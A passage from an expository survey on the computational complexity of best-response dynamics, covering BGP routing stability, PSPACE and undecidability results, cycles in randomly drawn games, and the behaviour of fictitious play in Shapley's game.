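Similar results hold outside routing. *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) credits Gottlob and others (2005) with showing that deciding whether a succinct game has a pure Nash equilibrium is NP-complete in general. Mirrokni and Skopalik proved NP-hardness for valid-utility games and for two-sided markets. In these markets, players on one side, such as employers, each choose a set of partners, and each partner goes to the player it ranks highest among those who chose it. The pure equilibria are the stable matchings of employers and partners.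 The proof again starts from 3-SAT and gives each clause two players whose best responses cycle unless the clause is true.

The stable paths problem lists each network's permitted paths explicitly, but real routers have rules, such as "reject any route that contains network 17". Translating rules into lists can take exponential time and space. In 1999, Griffin and Wilfong, in *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, studied a simplified BGP that works with the rules directly. They found that these questions are also hard:

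- Does a stable state exist for a single destination? (NP-complete)
- Is there a stable state in which a given network has a route to a given destination? (NP-complete)
- Is there exactly one stable state? (NP-hard)
- Will a system that has a stable state still have one after any k links fail? (NP-hard for every k above 0)

Telling whether play will settle is hard partly because the number of stable states can be very large. Griffin and Wilfong chain together pairs of networks, with each pair working like DISAGREE. A chain of n pairs has 2ⁿ stable states, one for every way of assigning true or false to the pairs.

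The link-cutting test by Yang and colleagues needs only one trial per link but can miss a second stable state, so it does not contradict the hardness of the third question.

### Can play get trapped?

A system may have a stable state and still get stuck oscillating forever, unable to reach it. Griffin and Wilfong call a set of states a trap if it has no exit and contains no stable state. Their example, PRECARIOUS, combines DISAGREE and BAD GADGET. Networks 1 and 2 form a DISAGREE pair, and the BAD GADGET networks can route through network 1 only while 1 uses its direct route.

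- If 1 routes through 2, BAD GADGET has no route to the destination and nothing in it changes. The whole system is stable.
- If 1 goes direct and 2 routes through 1, BAD GADGET has a route, and its networks oscillate forever.

The system has exactly one stable state, but if network 1 moves before network 2 at the start, play enters the trap. In NAUGHTY GADGET, by contrast, a well-timed move can always end the oscillation. Griffin and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a system has a trap is NP-hard.

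That result gave only a lower limit on the difficulty. A stable state is short to describe and easy to check, but a trap may contain exponentially many states, so there is no obvious short proof that it exists. In 2008, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou determined the exact difficulty of a closely related question by proving that deciding whether a system of BGP path preferences can oscillate is PSPACE-complete. In their routing model, as in the One-Round Game, each network's strategy is its next hop.

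So any exact criterion for safety must be hard to check, unless PSPACE is much easier than researchers believe. No refinement could therefore turn the absence of a dispute wheel, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary, into an exact test that is still easy to check.

### A game that counts

PSPACE-hardness proofs build games whose players carry out a computation as they make best responses. A small counter shows the idea. Three players, A, B and C, each choose 0 or 1:

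- A wants the number of 1s to be odd.
- B cares only while A is on 1, and then wants the number of 1s to be even.
- C cares only while A is on 0, and then wants the number of 1s to be even.

A player who doesn't care has the same payoff either way and stays put.

| C | B | A | Number of 1s | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
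| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |

After C's last switch, play returns to the first row. Exactly one player wants to switch at each profile, so all eight profiles form a single sink. The sequence is a Gray code, which goes through every combination of digits by changing one digit at a time.

Suppose instead that C cares about its own choice only while A is on 0 and B is on 1. The first seven rows stay the same, but in the last row nobody wants to switch. That profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, and play from every other profile leads to it.

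The same design works for any number of players. The first player wants an odd number of 1s. Every other player wants an even number, but only while the player just before it is on 1 and everyone before that player is on 0. The last player also wants an even number while all other players are on 0. With 30 players, play cycles through all 1,073,741,824 profiles. Without the last player's extra condition, play stops, but only after more than a billion switches from the all-zero profile. At one switch per second, it would take 34 years to see any difference between the two games.

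Anyone who recognises that the players are acting as a counter can predict the outcome without waiting. But players can carry out other computations in the same way, and most researchers believe there is no general shortcut for predicting the result of a long computation that uses little memory.

### Players that run any program

Mirrokni and Skopalik built weighted congestion games that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and an internal state. A fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and symbol, what the machine writes, where the head moves and what the next state is. In their game, the machine has a limited length of tape, and its parts are players:

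- One player's strategy is the machine's current state.
- One player's strategy is the position of the head.
- Each tape cell has a player whose strategy is the symbol in that cell.
- A transition player leads the others through each step of the machine.
- Control players remember which rule is in use, and a clock player starts the next step.

The players affect one another only through shared resources, which cost more when two players use them. A resource with a very high shared cost acts as a barrier. The transition player has a separate "read" strategy for every combination of state, position and symbol. All but the one that matches the machine's actual situation contain a barrier. A resource with a shared cost of 1 acts as a nudge, making another player's current strategy slightly worse than an alternative.

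One step of the machine takes a round of best responses:

1. While the clock player is on its trigger, waiting costs the transition player 100. It moves to the matching "read" strategy, which costs about 80.
2. This nudges one control player, which switches and so records the rule that applies.
3. The transition player moves to the matching "write" strategy, at a cost of about 60. This nudges the state player, the position player and one cell player to their new values.
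4. The transition player moves to a "verify" strategy, at a cost of about 40. Barriers keep it from doing so until the new values are in place.
5. The transition player moves to "done", which raises the clock player's cost. The clock player leaves its trigger, so waiting now costs the transition player nothing.
6. The transition player goes back to waiting, the clock player returns to its trigger, and the next round starts.

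At each point the only improving switches are the ones the simulation needs, so the players cannot deviate from the program. Barriers block a "halt" strategy until the machine reaches its halting state. Once the transition player takes that strategy, no player can gain by switching, so play has reached a pure equilibrium.

Any problem in PSPACE corresponds to a machine with limited tape that accepts or rejects its input. Mirrokni and Skopalik adjust the machine so that it halts if it would have rejected. If it accepts, or if a built-in counter detects that it has run for too long, it wipes its tape and starts again. If the machine never halts, play keeps returning to the starting profile, so that profile is in a sink. If it halts, play leaves the starting profile for good. Deciding whether a given profile is in a sink is therefore as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

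Play may begin with nonsense on the tape, but the counter ensures that the machine eventually either halts or restarts properly. A sink with more than one profile therefore exists exactly when the machine, started properly, runs forever.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

A program can answer both questions about sinks without storing the state graph. To find out whether play can get from profile s to profile t in at most 2³⁰ moves, it tries every profile m as a midpoint and checks whether play can get from s to m and from m to t in at most 2²⁹ moves each. It does the same for each half, and after 30 rounds of halving it only has to check single moves, which it can do directly from the payoffs. It needs to store only about 30 midpoints at a time, though trying every midpoint may take an enormous amount of time.

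A profile is in a sink exactly when every profile that play can reach from it can also lead back to it. A program can test this by checking the reachable profiles one at a time. To look for a sink with more than one profile, it searches all profiles for one that is in a sink and has a move to another profile.

### Which games are hard

Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that both questions are PSPACE-complete for weighted congestion games, valid-utility games and two-sided markets. They proved the same for congestion games in which all players add equally to the load but have their own delay functions. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou had earlier proved that deciding whether a profile is in a sink is PSPACE-hard for graphical games, where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours.

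Approximating the long-run probability that random play is at a given profile is also hard. This probability is positive exactly when the profile is in a sink. An approximation within a constant factor would distinguish zero from a positive number, and therefore show whether the profile is in a sink.

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on how many others choose each strategy but not on who they are. When the number of strategies is fixed, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is very easy. However, Mirrokni and Skopalik proved that deciding whether a profile is in a sink is PSPACE-complete. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, representing each number by how many players choose a given strategy. For instance, when the tape head is at position 7, seven of the identical "position" players choose one strategy and the rest choose another.

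### Networks as logic circuits

Routing systems can compute more directly. Chiesa, Cittadini and colleagues (2013), in *Using Routers to Build Logic Circuits*, built logic gates, clocks and memory out of small groups of routers with simple BGP configurations. Signals travel as the presence or absence of a route, where presence can stand for 1 and absence for 0, or the reverse.

A network that accepts a route from either of two neighbours can act as an OR gate, because it has a route to pass on if at least one of them does. A network can act as a NOT gate if it has a permanent route and prefers the route from its input neighbour, but announces only the permanent one. It then announces a route exactly when the input neighbour has none. These two gates can be combined into any other logic gate. The two stable states of a system like DISAGREE can store one bit, and an oscillating system can provide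 a clock.

Under assumptions they consider realistic, Chiesa and colleagues proved that BGP has the same computing power as a Turing machine. In his later thesis, *The Role of Routing Policies in the Internet* (2014), Chiesa points out that the memory and clock in the proof use two real configurations that had troubled operators for over a decade. He compares analysing BGP configurations to debugging an arbitrary computer program.

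Chiesa found that the main stability questions remain hard even if networks rank routes only by the neighbour they go through. They become tractable if the networks' filters also depend only on the neighbours involved. An example of such a filter is a provider's rule that traffic from one neighbour may continue to a second neighbour but not to a third.

### Delayed messages make the question undecidable

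The systems in all the proofs so far have finitely many states, so an algorithm that runs long enough can always find the answer. This is no longer true when announcements take time to arrive, because any number of messages can be in transit.

Engelberg and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether play settles under every fair schedule in this setting, even for games with only 11 players. If those players saw every move immediately and the payoffs were written out, a program could check all their strategy profiles for cycles in polynomial time.

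The proof uses the messages in transit as memory. A queue automaton is a machine that writes symbols at one end of a line and reads them from the other, and it can compute anything a Turing machine can. In the game, one group of players writes symbols by announcing strategies, and another group reads them as the announcements arrive and passes them back to the writers. The game settles from every starting state if and only if the machine halts from every starting state, which is undecidable.

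The construction is difficult partly because a schedule can start the players in a state that no run of the program would produce. Engelberg and colleagues therefore use a program that keeps a complete history of its computation, checks that history after every step, and halts if it finds an error.

The other obstacle is that messages can arrive too early or too late. To deal with this, Engelberg and colleagues designed the Increment Game, in which a leader counts up in a cycle and the other players copy the leader's number. Each player can also halt, which is always a best response. It is the only best response if the player sees a combination of numbers that cannot occur when messages arrive at the right pace. Once one player halts, all the others follow. Play can therefore avoid settling only if messages arrive in the right order, so the leader's number works as a clock for the whole system.

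### How much players would have to tell each other

Players who each know only their own payoffs may have to exchange a great deal of information to find out whether play will settle, even if they have unlimited computing power. Engelberg and colleagues proved that, with message delays, the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of players, even if everyone has just five strategies and best responses are unique.

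The proof starts from a problem called set disjointness. Each of n people holds a set of numbers between 1 and t. Either some number is in everybody's set, or no two people have any number in common. To tell these cases apart, the people must exchange at least about t/n bits.

To turn this into a game, give each player the strategies 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Assign four profiles to each number between 1 and t, so that adding 1 to everybody's strategy leads from each profile to the next and finally back to the start, with 0 following 3. Players respond as follows:

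- If the others appear to be at a profile that belongs to a number in the player's own set, it moves to the next strategy in the circle.
- Otherwise it plays 4.

If some number is in everybody's set, the players can cycle through its four profiles together forever. If no two sets overlap, at most one player wants to stay in any cycle, and the others move to 4. Delayed messages could still give the players conflicting beliefs that keep them all moving. To rule this out, Engelberg and colleagues choose profiles that differ from one another in more than two thirds of the players' strategies. Changing a player's beliefs from one cycle to another then takes many messages, and the players don't send enough of them. Exponentially many such profiles exist, so t can be exponentially large in n.

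Hart and Mansour showed in 2010 that players who see one another's moves may need exponential communication to find out whether play is certain to converge. Undecidability results and communication bounds hold however P, NP and PSPACE are related, because their proofs do not assume that any other problem is hard.

### What happens when players see every move

Engelberg and colleagues also studied the model of Jaggard and colleagues, in which players see every move but any group may move at once. In this model, deciding whether play settles under every fair schedule is PSPACE-complete, even if best responses are unique. A version of the question with a random schedule is also PSPACE-complete, so randomness can help a system settle without making it easier to predict whether it will.

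Delay can make the question easier. In games with two strategies per player and unique best responses, play with delays is guaranteed to settle exactly when the game is dominance-solvable. The players can check this by taking turns to announce that one of their strategies can no longer be a best response. Each player can lose only one strategy, so n players need at most n announcements. Without delays, answering the question for the same games can require exponential communication. Delays simplify the test because they allow schedules that give players such misleading information that play is guaranteed to settle in few games.

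An electronic circuit without a central clock can be modelled as a game. Each component is a player with two strategies, 0 and 1, and its output is a best response to its inputs. Engelberg and colleagues conclude that a program can decide in polynomial time whether such a circuit is certain to stabilise.

### Finding sinks in a game written out in full

If a game's description lists every payoff, finding all the sinks is easy because, as Biggar and Shames note, a program only has to traverse the preference graph. Hakim and colleagues show how to avoid building most of that graph.

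Suppose two players have 1,000 strategies each. There are a million profiles and, without ties, 999 million improving switches. A player can make any of these switches in steps, moving to the next better strategy each time. Hakim and colleagues therefore sort each player's strategies by payoff, holding the other players' choices fixed, and draw an arc only from each strategy to the next better one. In the example, this leaves just under two million arcs without changing which profiles can reach one another. Where strategies tie, extra arcs let the player move back and forth among them. A standard algorithm then finds the strongly connected components in time proportional to the size of this smaller graph.

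The total time is nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. This is consistent with the PSPACE results, because a succinct game's table is exponentially larger than its description. For the 30-player counter, an algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the table still has to go through more than a billion profiles.

Computing the probability that random play ends in each sink is somewhat slower. Hakim and colleagues can do this for every starting profile in time proportional to E^(4/3), where E is the number of arcs, even if the game has ties.

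Mixed Nash equilibria seem to be much harder to find than sinks in games of this kind. Biggar and colleagues recall that an efficient algorithm for finding these equilibria would exist only if P equalled PPAD. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by arguments similar to Brouwer's theorem.

### When play is certain to settle but the end is hard to find

Play always settles in a potential game, but it can be hard to tell where. *Avoiding the Worst* reports that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for succinct potential games.

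The radios in the example by Konda and colleagues are such a case if they have exact information about how strongly they interfere with one another. The total interference they avoid is then a potential, so they eventually stop switching. An arrangement is stable when no single radio can raise this total by changing channel. Finding a stable arrangement is PLS-complete. It is the local version of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible.

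The time to settle also depends on how players respond. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) compares ordinary best responses with best responses that allow for tiny mistakes by the other players. In some potential games, ordinary best responses settle after polynomially many steps, while those that allow for mistakes can take exponentially many. In other potential games, the reverse is true.

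Finding a sink in a valid-utility game is PLS-hard. In basic-utility games, a special case, the social value is a potential, so the sinks are pure equilibria, ties aside. Finding a sink in these games means finding a solution that no single player can improve. In other valid-utility games a sink can be a large cycle, so the general search may be harder.

### What an operator can still check

These results rule out an algorithm that is fast on every input, but they don't measure how often difficult inputs occur. The proofs use carefully engineered systems containing counters or sets of routers that test logical formulas, which real networks don't usually have. For independent networks, private policies are the more immediate obstacle, because a program would not have the input it needs.

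Several kinds of system have efficient tests:

- **Few players who see every move.** If the number of players is fixed, the number of profiles is polynomial in the number of strategies, so a program can search all of them for cycles.
- **Two players with delayed messages.** Engelberg and colleagues give a polynomial-time test that works even when there are ties, although the number of messages in transit has no limit.
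- **Two strategies each, with delays and unique best responses.** The test is dominance-solvability.
- **Neighbour-based routing with restricted filters.** These are the policies for which Chiesa found stability tractable.
- **Routing systems that list their permitted paths.** A program can look for a dispute wheel. It draws an arrow from path Q to another network's path Q′ if the network that owns Q has a permitted path that continues along Q′ and ranks it at least as high as Q. A loop of arrows is a dispute wheel. If there is no loop, the system is safe, but if there is one, the question remains open.

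Operators can also check where routes will end up without deciding whether they will settle. *CB-VER* (2026) describes a tool for checking network configurations. The user specifies a set of routes for each node, and the tool tries to prove that, under every fair schedule, the node's route eventually enters the set and stays there. The user doesn't need to know which route the node will end up with, or whether its route will ever stop changing. For network 1 in the three-network example, the set could contain 1-3-0 and 1-0. Network 1 switches between these two routes forever, but it always has one of them.

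## How often randomly drawn games cycle

The hardness proofs rely on games built to be difficult. Researchers study how ordinary games behave by drawing games at random and examining their state graphs.

### The model

In the standard model, every payoff is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Best responses depend only on the order of the payoffs, so the choice of distribution doesn't matter. For each combination of the other players' strategies, each of a player's m strategies is equally likely to be the best response. These best responses are independent across players and combinations, so all possible best-response graphs are equally likely.

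A profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy has the highest payoff against the other players' strategies. With n players and m strategies each, a given profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/mⁿ. There are mⁿ profiles, so the expected number of equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game.

With two players and two strategies each, four draws give 16 possible graphs. Two of these are the cycle of matching pennies, one in each direction, and have no equilibrium, so one game in eight never settles. Two are like Coordination and have two equilibria, and the other twelve have one.

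Rinott and Scarsini showed in 2000 that the number of pure equilibria in large randomly drawn games approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37 per cent of these games (a share of 1/e) therefore have no pure equilibrium, so play cannot settle under any order of moves.

### Cycles between two players

Longer cycles can be counted in much the same way. Suppose two players take turns, and each uses ℓ strategies in a cycle of 2ℓ profiles. A particular cycle of this kind requires 2ℓ draws to come out right, so it has probability 1/m^(2ℓ). By counting the possible cycles, Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, find that the expected number of this length is

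(1/ℓ) · (1 − 1/m)² · (1 − 2/m)² ⋯ (1 − (ℓ − 1)/m)².

For ℓ = 1 this is 1, the expected number of equilibria. For ℓ = 2 and m = 2 it is 1/8, the chance of drawing matching pennies. When m is large, the expected number of cycles is about 1/2 for cycles of four profiles and 1/3 for cycles of six. The product shrinks quickly once ℓ passes √m, and the longest cycle typically has a length proportional to √m.

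Each of these cycles is a sink of the best-response graph. At every profile on it, one player has just made its best response, so only the other wants to switch. The cycles and the pure equilibria are the only sinks, and their expected total grows like half the natural logarithm of m. Summing the formula gives an expected total of about 3.8 sinks when each player has 1,000 strategies and 7.2 when each has a million.

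Play often fails to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Heinrich and colleagues proved that two players with m strategies each, starting at a random profile, reach a pure equilibrium with probability about √(π/m). With 1,000 strategies each, this is 5.6 per cent, although 63 per cent of such games have a pure equilibrium. Play is about as likely to end in a cycle of any other given short length, because longer cycles are rarer but can be reached from more starting points. With 1,000 strategies each, play has begun to repeat itself within 90 moves about 87 per cent of the time.

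### Competing and shared interests

Karelas and colleagues compare five kinds of two-player game. Row's payoffs are random in all five, and the kinds differ in how Column's payoffs relate to Row's.

| Kind | Column's payoff | Expected pure equilibria when m = 10 | Expected sinks when m is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | drawn separately | 1 | ½ ln m |
| Symmetric | what Row would get with the roles exchanged | 1.9 | ¾ ln m |
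| Antisymmetric | minus what Row would get with the roles exchanged | 0.9 | ½ ln m |
| Zero-sum | minus Row's | 0.0001 | ½ ln m |
| Common-interest | the same as Row's | 5.3 | m/2 |

In a randomly drawn common-interest game with m strategies per player, a profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the largest of the 2m − 1 payoffs in its row and column. Each profile has a 1/(2m − 1) chance of being an equilibrium, so the expected number of equilibria is m²/(2m − 1). Best responses can't cycle because each one raises the shared payoff. The longest run of best responses has only about ln m / ln ln m steps, or about five when each player has a million strategies.

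In a zero-sum game, Row's payoff at an equilibrium must be the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. With m strategies per player, the expected number of equilibria is (m!)²/(2m − 1)!, or about one in every 9,000 games when m = 10. Large zero-sum games have no more of the longer cycles than games with independent payoffs, but they rarely have an equilibrium, so play usually has to end in a cycle.

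Symmetric games have extra cycles because a cycle can be its own mirror image when the players swap roles. Such a cycle requires only half as many random draws to have particular outcomes. The six-profile cycle in rock, paper, scissors is an example.

In large random two-player games, even a little common interest makes best-response play very likely to settle. Karelas and colleagues cite work by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini in which the two players' payoffs at each profile are equal with probability p and independent otherwise. As the number of strategies grows, the chance that best responses reach a pure equilibrium tends to 1 for any p above zero, but to 0 when p = 0.

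This assumes that the players take turns. In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) proved that if two players with many strategies move simultaneously, play quickly falls into a cycle of two profiles. As in DISAGREE, each profile is one player's switch away from two different equilibria. In their simulations with three or more players, simultaneous play usually reached an equilibrium.

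### Many players

With more players, each profile has more ways in and out. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. This is stronger than weak acyclicity, which requires a path to only one of them. They proved that among n-player games with a pure equilibrium and no ties, the share that are not connected is at most e^(−cn) for some positive constant c, provided the number of strategies per player is at most a small multiple of √(n/ln n).

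Suppose 20 players have two strategies each. Each of the roughly one million profiles is joined by arcs to 20 others, one for each player who could switch strategies. The direction of each arc is random, so a typical profile has about ten arcs in and ten arcs out. The proof shows that these typical profiles almost always form one giant strongly connected component. Any profile with at least one arc out can almost certainly reach this component. The component can almost certainly reach any equilibrium, because all 20 of an equilibrium's arcs point in.

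Almost all games still have cycles. If all but two players keep their strategies fixed, the other two play a small game that contains a cycle with probability at least 1/8. With ten players and two strategies each, players 1 and 2 alone have 256 such games, one for each combination of the others' choices. The chance that none of them contains a cycle is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. Potential games are therefore extremely rare in this model, but games with an equilibrium that play cannot reach are extremely rare too.

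The proof also shows that in the 37 per cent of games without a pure equilibrium, nearly all profiles typically belong to a single sink, so the sink rules out almost no profiles.

These results limit the practical importance of a 2006 theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell. Under that theorem, if players know only their own preferences and the last profile, no rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The proof uses a cycle in which each profile has exactly one arc out, as in the three-network example. In a random game with n players and two strategies each, a given profile has exactly one arc out with probability n/2ⁿ, which is 3/8 for three players but about one in 52,000 for 20. Best responses with inertia are therefore certain to reach an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have one.

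But they may take a very long time. Johnston and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially, and their theorems are only about whether a path exists.

### Many strategies

In their 2026 paper, Johnston and colleagues kept the number of players fixed and let the number of strategies grow. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to 0 per cent for two players, 98.7 per cent for three and 99.998 per cent for four. If the number of players grows instead, the share tends to 100 per cent, however many strategies each player has.

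The number for three players comes from tracing paths backwards from an equilibrium. The equilibrium has won three draws, one per player, and play can step to it from any profile that lost one of them. Each of the m − 1 losers in a draw may have won either of its own two other draws, with probability 1/m each, so each draw leads back to about two earlier draws on average. The paths branch like a family tree in which the number of children per person follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. Such a family dies out with probability 0.203. One family starts from each of the equilibrium's three draws, and the equilibrium is cut off from most of the game only if all three die out, which has probability 0.203³, or about 0.8 per cent. The share of unconnected games is slightly higher, at 1.3 per cent, because a game may have several equilibria and is unconnected if any one of them is cut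 off.

With two players, each draw leads back to only one earlier draw on average, and a branching process of this kind always dies out, so almost no large two-player game is connected. The preference graph, however, allows any improving switch. Johnston and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that in this graph, among two-player games with an equilibrium, the share in which every profile can reach one tends to 1 as the games grow.

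### Fixed turns and random turns

Play can follow a path to equilibrium only if the order of moves allows it. Heinrich and colleagues compared random order with a fixed rotation in games with more than two players. Let q be the number of strategy combinations available to the opponents of the player with the most strategies. Under a fixed rotation, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is roughly 1/√q, up to factors that grow much more slowly.

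Play repeats forever once a player faces a combination of the other players' strategies that it has already faced. With random payoffs, this happens after about √q rounds, where q is the number of such combinations, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. Each round has roughly a 1/q chance of reaching an equilibrium, so the total chance is about 1/√q. For 40 players with two strategies each, an upper bound on the total chance is 0.17 per cent.

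Under random order, the chance of reaching an equilibrium in simulations quickly settled near 63 per cent, which is the share of games that have one. Two players are an exception, because random order only makes them repeat turns that change nothing, so their chance is the same as under strict alternation. Other simulations repeated a longer, partly random sequence of turns. With three players, longer sequences reached an equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took more moves on average.

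### Cycles as a predictor of failed learning

Few people switch to a best response at every turn, so it matters whether these cycles say anything about more realistic behaviour. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, tested this with six learning rules in two-player games:

- **Reinforcement learning:** players repeat what has paid well.
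- **Fictitious play:** players respond to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices.
- **Replicator dynamics:** strategies that do better than average become more likely.
- **Experience-weighted attraction:** a rule that combines features of several others and fits laboratory data well.
- **The same rule with noise:** players see one random choice by the opponent at a time.
- **Level-k learning:** players anticipate the opponent's next adjustment.

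They drew 1,000 games with 20 strategies per player and ran each rule from 100 random starting points in each game. They also scored each game by dividing the number of strategies a player has in best-response cycles by that number plus the number of pure equilibria. A game with one pure equilibrium and one four-profile cycle, which involves two strategies per player, scores 2/3.

Across groups of games with the same cycles and equilibria, the weighted R² between this score and how often a rule failed to converge was above 0.75 for every rule, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Replacing all best-response payoffs with 1 and all others with 0 made the fit close to perfect for every rule except fictitious play, which often converges to mixed equilibria. With the original payoffs, a player may choose a strategy that is nearly as good as its best response, which can let play escape a cycle.

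The score predicts averages rather than individual games. The rules converged together only about 60 per cent of the time, and when play failed to converge, it was typically chaotic and did not usually follow the best-response cycle. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that cycles indicate a more complex payoff structure, which makes equilibrium harder to reach.

They then varied the size of the game and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. When each player had ten strategies and the correlation was −0.7, only 2.7 per cent of games had no best-response cycle. With 30 strategies each and uncorrelated payoffs, 16 per cent had no cycle, 48 per cent had both cycles and equilibria, and 36 per cent had only cycles.

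### What random payoffs leave out

Pangallo and colleagues give road traffic and internet packets as examples of complicated, competitive games. They argue that if such games are typical, equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour, and if they are not, the reason needs explaining. For road traffic, part of the explanation is that congestion games have a potential. Johnston and colleagues accept that such games are vanishingly rare in their model but matter in practice, and they suggest studying games with local interactions separately.

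The results for many players can reverse when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Suppose 40 players with two strategies each interact only in 20 separate pairs, with random payoffs in each pair. A pair has an equilibrium with probability 7/8, so the whole game has one with probability (7/8)^20, or about 7 per cent, compared with about 63 per cent if every player's payoff depends on everyone. The expected number of equilibria is still 1, but they are concentrated in a few games. In the other 93 per cent, at least one pair cycles forever, as in matching pennies, whatever the other 38 players do.

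Routing is local in this way, since a network's payoff depends only on the networks along its possible routes. If the three networks in the earlier example permit only their usual paths, they will oscillate no matter how many other networks join the internet. In a random game, by contrast, extra players almost always create a way out of a cycle.

Routing policies can also make settling much more likely than the random model suggests. Networks that follow the Gao-Rexford conditions always settle, because their preferences and exports follow the same commercial hierarchy. Independent draws would almost never produce this pattern, so the 37 per cent and 63 per cent figures don't estimate how often BGP oscillates. Such an estimate would need a random model of networks' links, business relationships and exceptions to the usual rules, and the result would depend on how common those exceptions are.

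## Why learning rules with mixed strategies cycle

Pangallo and colleagues found that more realistic learning rules also tend not to settle in games with many best-response cycles. Players using these rules keep track of which strategies have done well so far and adjust gradually, instead of just responding to the latest move. This damps the cycles in some games, but in others the players keep going round the same profiles, more and more slowly.

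### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is one of the oldest learning rules. Each player counts how often its opponent has used each strategy and plays a best response to those frequencies, as if they were a mixed strategy. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an update formula that amounts to this:

new frequency = (k × old frequency + latest move) / (k + 1)

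Here k is the number of rounds so far, and the latest move counts as 1 for the strategy just used and 0 for the others. If Column has shown heads in three of four rounds and then shows tails, its frequency of heads falls from 3/4 to 3/5. Later rounds change the frequency less because k grows.

Equivalently, a player adds up what each of its strategies would have earned over all the rounds so far and plays the one with the highest total.

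Suppose the players in matching pennies both start with heads, and a player whose totals are tied repeats its last move. They then cycle through the same four profiles as under best-response dynamics, but stay longer at each: two rounds at (heads, tails), four at (tails, tails), six at (tails, heads), eight at (heads, heads), and so on. Each run is only two rounds longer than the one before, so it makes up a smaller share of the history. After 99 runs, or 9,901 rounds, the latest run accounts for 2 per cent of play and Row has shown heads 49 per cent of the time. The frequencies approach the equilibrium, although the players never stop cycling.

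Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. Later authors proved convergence for potential games and, ties aside, for two-player games in which one player has only two strategies.

The frequencies can approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. Suppose Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and nothing otherwise, but Column can stay out by paying Row 1/4. In equilibrium, Row can show heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. While Row's frequency of heads is inside this range, Column stays out, and Row's totals for heads and tails grow equally fast. Row enters the range already favouring one side, so it keeps playing that side until its frequency leaves the range. Moon proves that in games of this kind the frequencies never converge to a single point, however the players break ties.

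### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the frequencies stay away from equilibrium. Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, specified only how the players rank three outcomes. In terms of rock, paper, scissors, these are a win for Row, a win for Column and a draw. Each player likes its own win best and a draw least. With the payoffs used earlier, the game is:

| Row, Column | rock | paper | scissors |
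|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **paper** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **scissors** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability 1/3. At any profile that is not a draw, the loser's best response is the move that beats the winner's move. If the loser switches to it each time, play goes from (rock, scissors) to (rock, paper), (scissors, paper), (scissors, rock), (paper, rock), (paper, scissors) and back to (rock, scissors).

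Fictitious play follows the same cycle, and the totals show how long each run lasts. Take the run at (scissors, paper), which ends when Column's total for rock overtakes its total for paper. Rock gains 1 per round on paper during this run, so the run lasts as many rounds as paper's lead was worth at the start. That lead has two parts:

- In the previous run, at (rock, paper), paper gained 2 per round on rock.
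- Paper was already ahead when that run began. It had just caught up with scissors, and scissors had gained 1 per round on rock in each of the two runs before.

By symmetry, the same holds for every run. Ignoring rounding, its length is

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + T(n − 2) + T(n − 3).

If the first three runs last one round each, the next six last 4, 10, 25, 64, 163 and 415 rounds. Each run is eventually about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so by its end it makes up about 61 per cent of all play so far. The frequencies therefore cannot settle. Column's overall frequency of paper, for instance, keeps swinging between about 2 and 85 per cent.

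Whether play cycles may depend on where it starts. Shapley assumed that each player begins with a particular pure strategy. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started one game of this class from random mixed strategies instead, and play converged to the equilibrium about a third of the time. That share is surprisingly high, because *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* describes the equilibrium as unstable, with nearby play spiralling away towards the cycle. A result from one game is weak evidence that random starts prevent cycling in general.

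Human players may not behave this way either. In the laboratory experiment in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs repeatedly played one of two three-by-three games. Theory predicted that learning would reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other. Play cycled strongly in both, but average play was close to equilibrium. One possible explanation is that people forget. Runs lengthen in Shapley's game because the learning rule counts the first round as much as the latest, and few people would keep playing a losing action for 163 rounds because of old results.

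### The replicator dynamic

Fictitious play jumps from one pure strategy to another. Under the replicator dynamic, players change their probabilities smoothly. For each strategy s of a player,

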